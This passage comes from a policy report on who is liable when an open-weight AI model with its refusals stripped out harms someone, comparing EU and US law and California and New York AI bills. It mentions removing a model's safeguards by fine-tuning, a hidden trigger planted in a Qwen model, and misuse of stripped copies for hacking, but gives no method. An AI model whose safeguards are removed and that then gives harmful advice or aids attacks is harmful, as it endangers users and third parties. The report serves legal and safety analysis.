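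A business that sells access to a stripped copy would probably be liable on one of these grounds. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part of the product it did not change, but fine-tuning can alter weights throughout a model, so such a part may be hard to identify. A hobbyist who gives the copy away is probably outside the Directive.

The firm that sells the app is liable, as its manufacturer, for defective components it builds into the app, including free software whose own developer is exempt. It cannot exclude that liability in its terms of service. If several parties are liable, the customer can recover the whole amount from any one of them, and that party can then seek a share from the others.

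The firm could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, even if a small firm did not have it. Sending the model a few harmful requests would reveal that it does not refuse them, so the defence would fail here. It might work for a well-hidden trigger like the one ProjectDiscovery planted in a Qwen model.

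### What the customer must prove, and which losses count

In principle the customer must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That would be very difficult if she had to explain why a model with billions of weights produced one bad answer. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, and to compile documents that do not yet exist. If the firm fails to comply, the court presumes the app was defective.

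The court will also presume that the app was defective if it broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, was likely. The European Union gives AI as an example of such difficulty, and adds that a claimant can establish the difficulty without explaining how the system works. The firm can try to rebut each presumption.

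The Directive covers only individuals, and only certain losses:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless its owner used it exclusively for work;
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

The hospital patient qualifies under the Directive, but the tenants of the lettings agency in the previous section would not if a hijacked agent only leaked their bank details. A privacy breach or a purely financial loss is not enough, so they would have to rely on data protection law or other national rules.

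The manufacturer of a defective product remains liable even if someone else's crime contributed to the harm. If a hacker had exploited a security flaw in the app to change the dose it recommended, the firm would still owe the customer full compensation, although her own carelessness could reduce it. She has three years to sue, starting when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to hold liable. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

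### Which countries are ready

The directive originally applied its new rules to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to after 8 December, which closed a one-day gap between the old rules and the new. Which rules apply depends on when the product reached the market, not when it caused harm. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so the old rules would govern a claim against Z.ai over that release. If someone built an app on GLM-5.3 and first sold it in 2027, the new rules would govern a claim over the app.

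Each EU country must write the Directive into its own law by 9 December, and at least five have done so. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), and the Netherlands Enterprise Agency's *More parties liable for defective products* confirms that the Dutch act has passed. In late summer, however, Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Ireland had not published a draft when Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) appeared on 4 December, though the Irish government said it would meet the deadline.

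Inside Privacy notes that the Directive does not apply directly in member states. A customer in a country that misses the deadline may therefore have to start with the old national law, under which it was less clear that software was a product.

National laws will also differ in ways that affect this case. Finland does not plan to allow the defence that a defect was undiscoverable. A&O Shearman reports that German courts will be able to order disclosure from third parties, including suppliers and software providers. The customer could then seek the original developer's test records without suing the developer. If the developer refused, the court could impose penalties but could not presume that the app was defective.

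### The same injury in the United States

American liability law is mostly state law, and it relies more on fault than the EU directive does. To win a negligence claim, the customer must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and injured her as a result. Product liability can apply without fault, particularly when a product departs from its intended design. Many states judge bad designs and missing warnings by a test close to negligence.

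American courts have not settled whether software is a product under product liability law. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected product liability claims by two readers who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in a book were not a product, but suggested in passing that software might be different.

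In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character Technologies to proceed after the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used its chatbot. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The case concerned a closed service and the ruling came before any trial, but the component theory could matter to developers whose models other companies use in their products.

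Bad advice about medicines looks much like bad advice about mushrooms, so the customer's lawyers would probably attack the firm's design choices, such as building a health app on a model that doesn't refuse questions, and add a negligence claim. That claim looks strong against the firm, which chose the copy because it no longer declined medical questions.

Her claim against the first developer is much weaker. She can show that the alteration was foreseeable, since any developer of an open-weight model now knows that people will publish copies without safeguards. But in many states, a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that someone substantially altered the product after it left the manufacturer's control. In some of these states the defence fails if the alteration was foreseeable, while in others it may still succeed. The developer would also argue that it never recommended the model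 for medical use and that the firm made the final choice.

Her case would be harder if a hacker had used the stripped copy to break into a pharmacy's computers and change her prescription. Courts often treat a deliberate crime as a new cause that ends the responsibility of anyone earlier in the chain. The main exception is for conduct that was careless because it made that kind of crime more likely. She could argue that releasing a model that is good at hacking and has easily removed safeguards fits this exception.

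A court might still decide that the developer owed her no duty. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers did not owe people shot with illegally obtained guns a duty of care in marketing their products, because the connection between the makers and the victims was too remote and the group of possible claimants was very large. Both reasons apply at least as well to the developer of a model that anyone can download.

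Marginal risk would also come up as a question of causation. The developer would argue that the hacker could have done the same with another model. If several equally capable open-weight models were available, the claimant might struggle to show that the harm would not have happened without this release.

The MIT licence supplies the model "as is" and disclaims liability, but that does not stop her from suing, because the licence is an agreement between the developer and people who use the model under it, and she never accepted it. American law has let injured strangers sue manufacturers since *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), in which a man hurt when a car wheel collapsed won damages from the carmaker although he had bought the car from a dealer. The firm used the model on the licence's terms, so it would find it difficult to recover from the developer what it had paid her.

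### SB 1047 and the duty to consider modified copies

In SB 1047, California's legislature tried to define in advance what care a developer owes. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was the fullest American attempt to make developers answer for modified copies. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a computing cost above $100 million, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new model. That number of operations is 30 per cent of the threshold for the original model, close to the fraction the European Commission later chose.

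Below that line, the original developer kept its duties. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent the model and its "derivatives" from doing so. It could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. Its testing had to cover later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards.

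The bill defined critical harms as mass casualties from weapons such as biological ones, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and harms of similar gravity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, thereby adopting a version of marginal risk.

The wording left a gap for inexpensive changes. Read literally, the list of derivatives included fine-tuned copies below the computing threshold only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Removing the refusals from GLM-5.3 cost Anthropic about $4,400. A copy like that might have counted as a derivative only once somebody combined it with other software, though the developer would still have had to consider the change in its tests.

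If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. A developer that had spent $100 million on computing would have faced a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have sought damages. The bill would not have directly helped the customer in the health app case, because her injury was far below a critical harm and the bill gave her no right to sue under it, though it did not affect her other legal claims.

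Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher with her own start-up, argued that the bill would harm American innovation. The particular worry for open models was that developers would be held responsible for what other people did with copies the developers could not monitor or shut down.

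Supporters replied that developers could still publish any covered model they had tested and reasonably judged safe, as SafeSecureAI's *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* explains. The cost threshold also exempted nearly all start-ups, and the duty to be able to shut a model down applied only to copies the developer controlled. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) says the bill imposed no civil penalties without actual harm or an imminent threat, though a court could order a developer to fix an unreasonable risk earlier.

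These replies address the fear that every open release would become illegal. But a developer whose model is dangerous once altered would still have had to withhold the weights or find a safeguard that survives fine-tuning, and nobody has a reliable one. Supporters saw placing this burden on developers as the purpose of the bill.

Newsom instead argued, in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. The health app illustrates this, since a model far below the threshold could have given the same advice. He also criticised the bill for imposing strict standards on even basic uses of a large model, without considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting.

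### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but relies mainly on disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

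Neither law, in its final form, contains SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, or its duty of reasonable care over derivatives. Neither gives an injured customer a new right to compensation. The laws could help her indirectly, because a published safety framework is evidence of which dangers the developer knew about and what it promised to do.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so displacing SB 53 or the RAISE Act would take federal legislation or a successful court challenge.

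### Where the cost does most good

Liability also affects what companies do before anyone is hurt. A rule that makes the product maker pay, as the EU's does for the health app, gives that firm a reason to choose its model carefully, test it and buy insurance. Unlike the model's developer, the firm knows that its customers will ask about medicines. It is also easy to find, and it can include the expected cost of injuries in its price.

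The drawback, as with unsigned model files, is that many small firms have to repeat the same check. Suppose 2,000 firms use a model and each spends $5,000 testing it for the same fault. Together they spend $10 million, when the developer might have found the fault for $500,000. If the firms bear all the cost, they may prefer suppliers that offer a warranty, and a developer or hosting company could charge for one. Free weights would then cost more to use, but the price would be closer to their real cost.

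Making the developer pay would encourage worst-case testing before release, when the developer can still act on the results. But a developer that gives a model away earns little from each user and captures only a small part of the benefit to hospitals, researchers and small companies. If it had to pay for every injury, it might withhold models that do far more good than harm. The rule would also affect developers unevenly, because an American court could more easily collect from Meta than from a company in Beijing.

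Whoever deliberately removes a model's safeguards is the easiest party to blame. Liability should deter a business that sells the altered model under its own name, but it will hardly affect an anonymous uploader with no assets, and may only encourage more people to hide their names.

None of these rules works well when a criminal runs the stripped copy directly. The victim then has no product maker to sue, and the criminal may be impossible to find or unable to pay. The victim would have to sue the developer or the modifier on the legal theories that courts are least likely to accept. SB 1047 targeted the most extreme cases of this kind and would have required the developer to consider them before publishing the weights.
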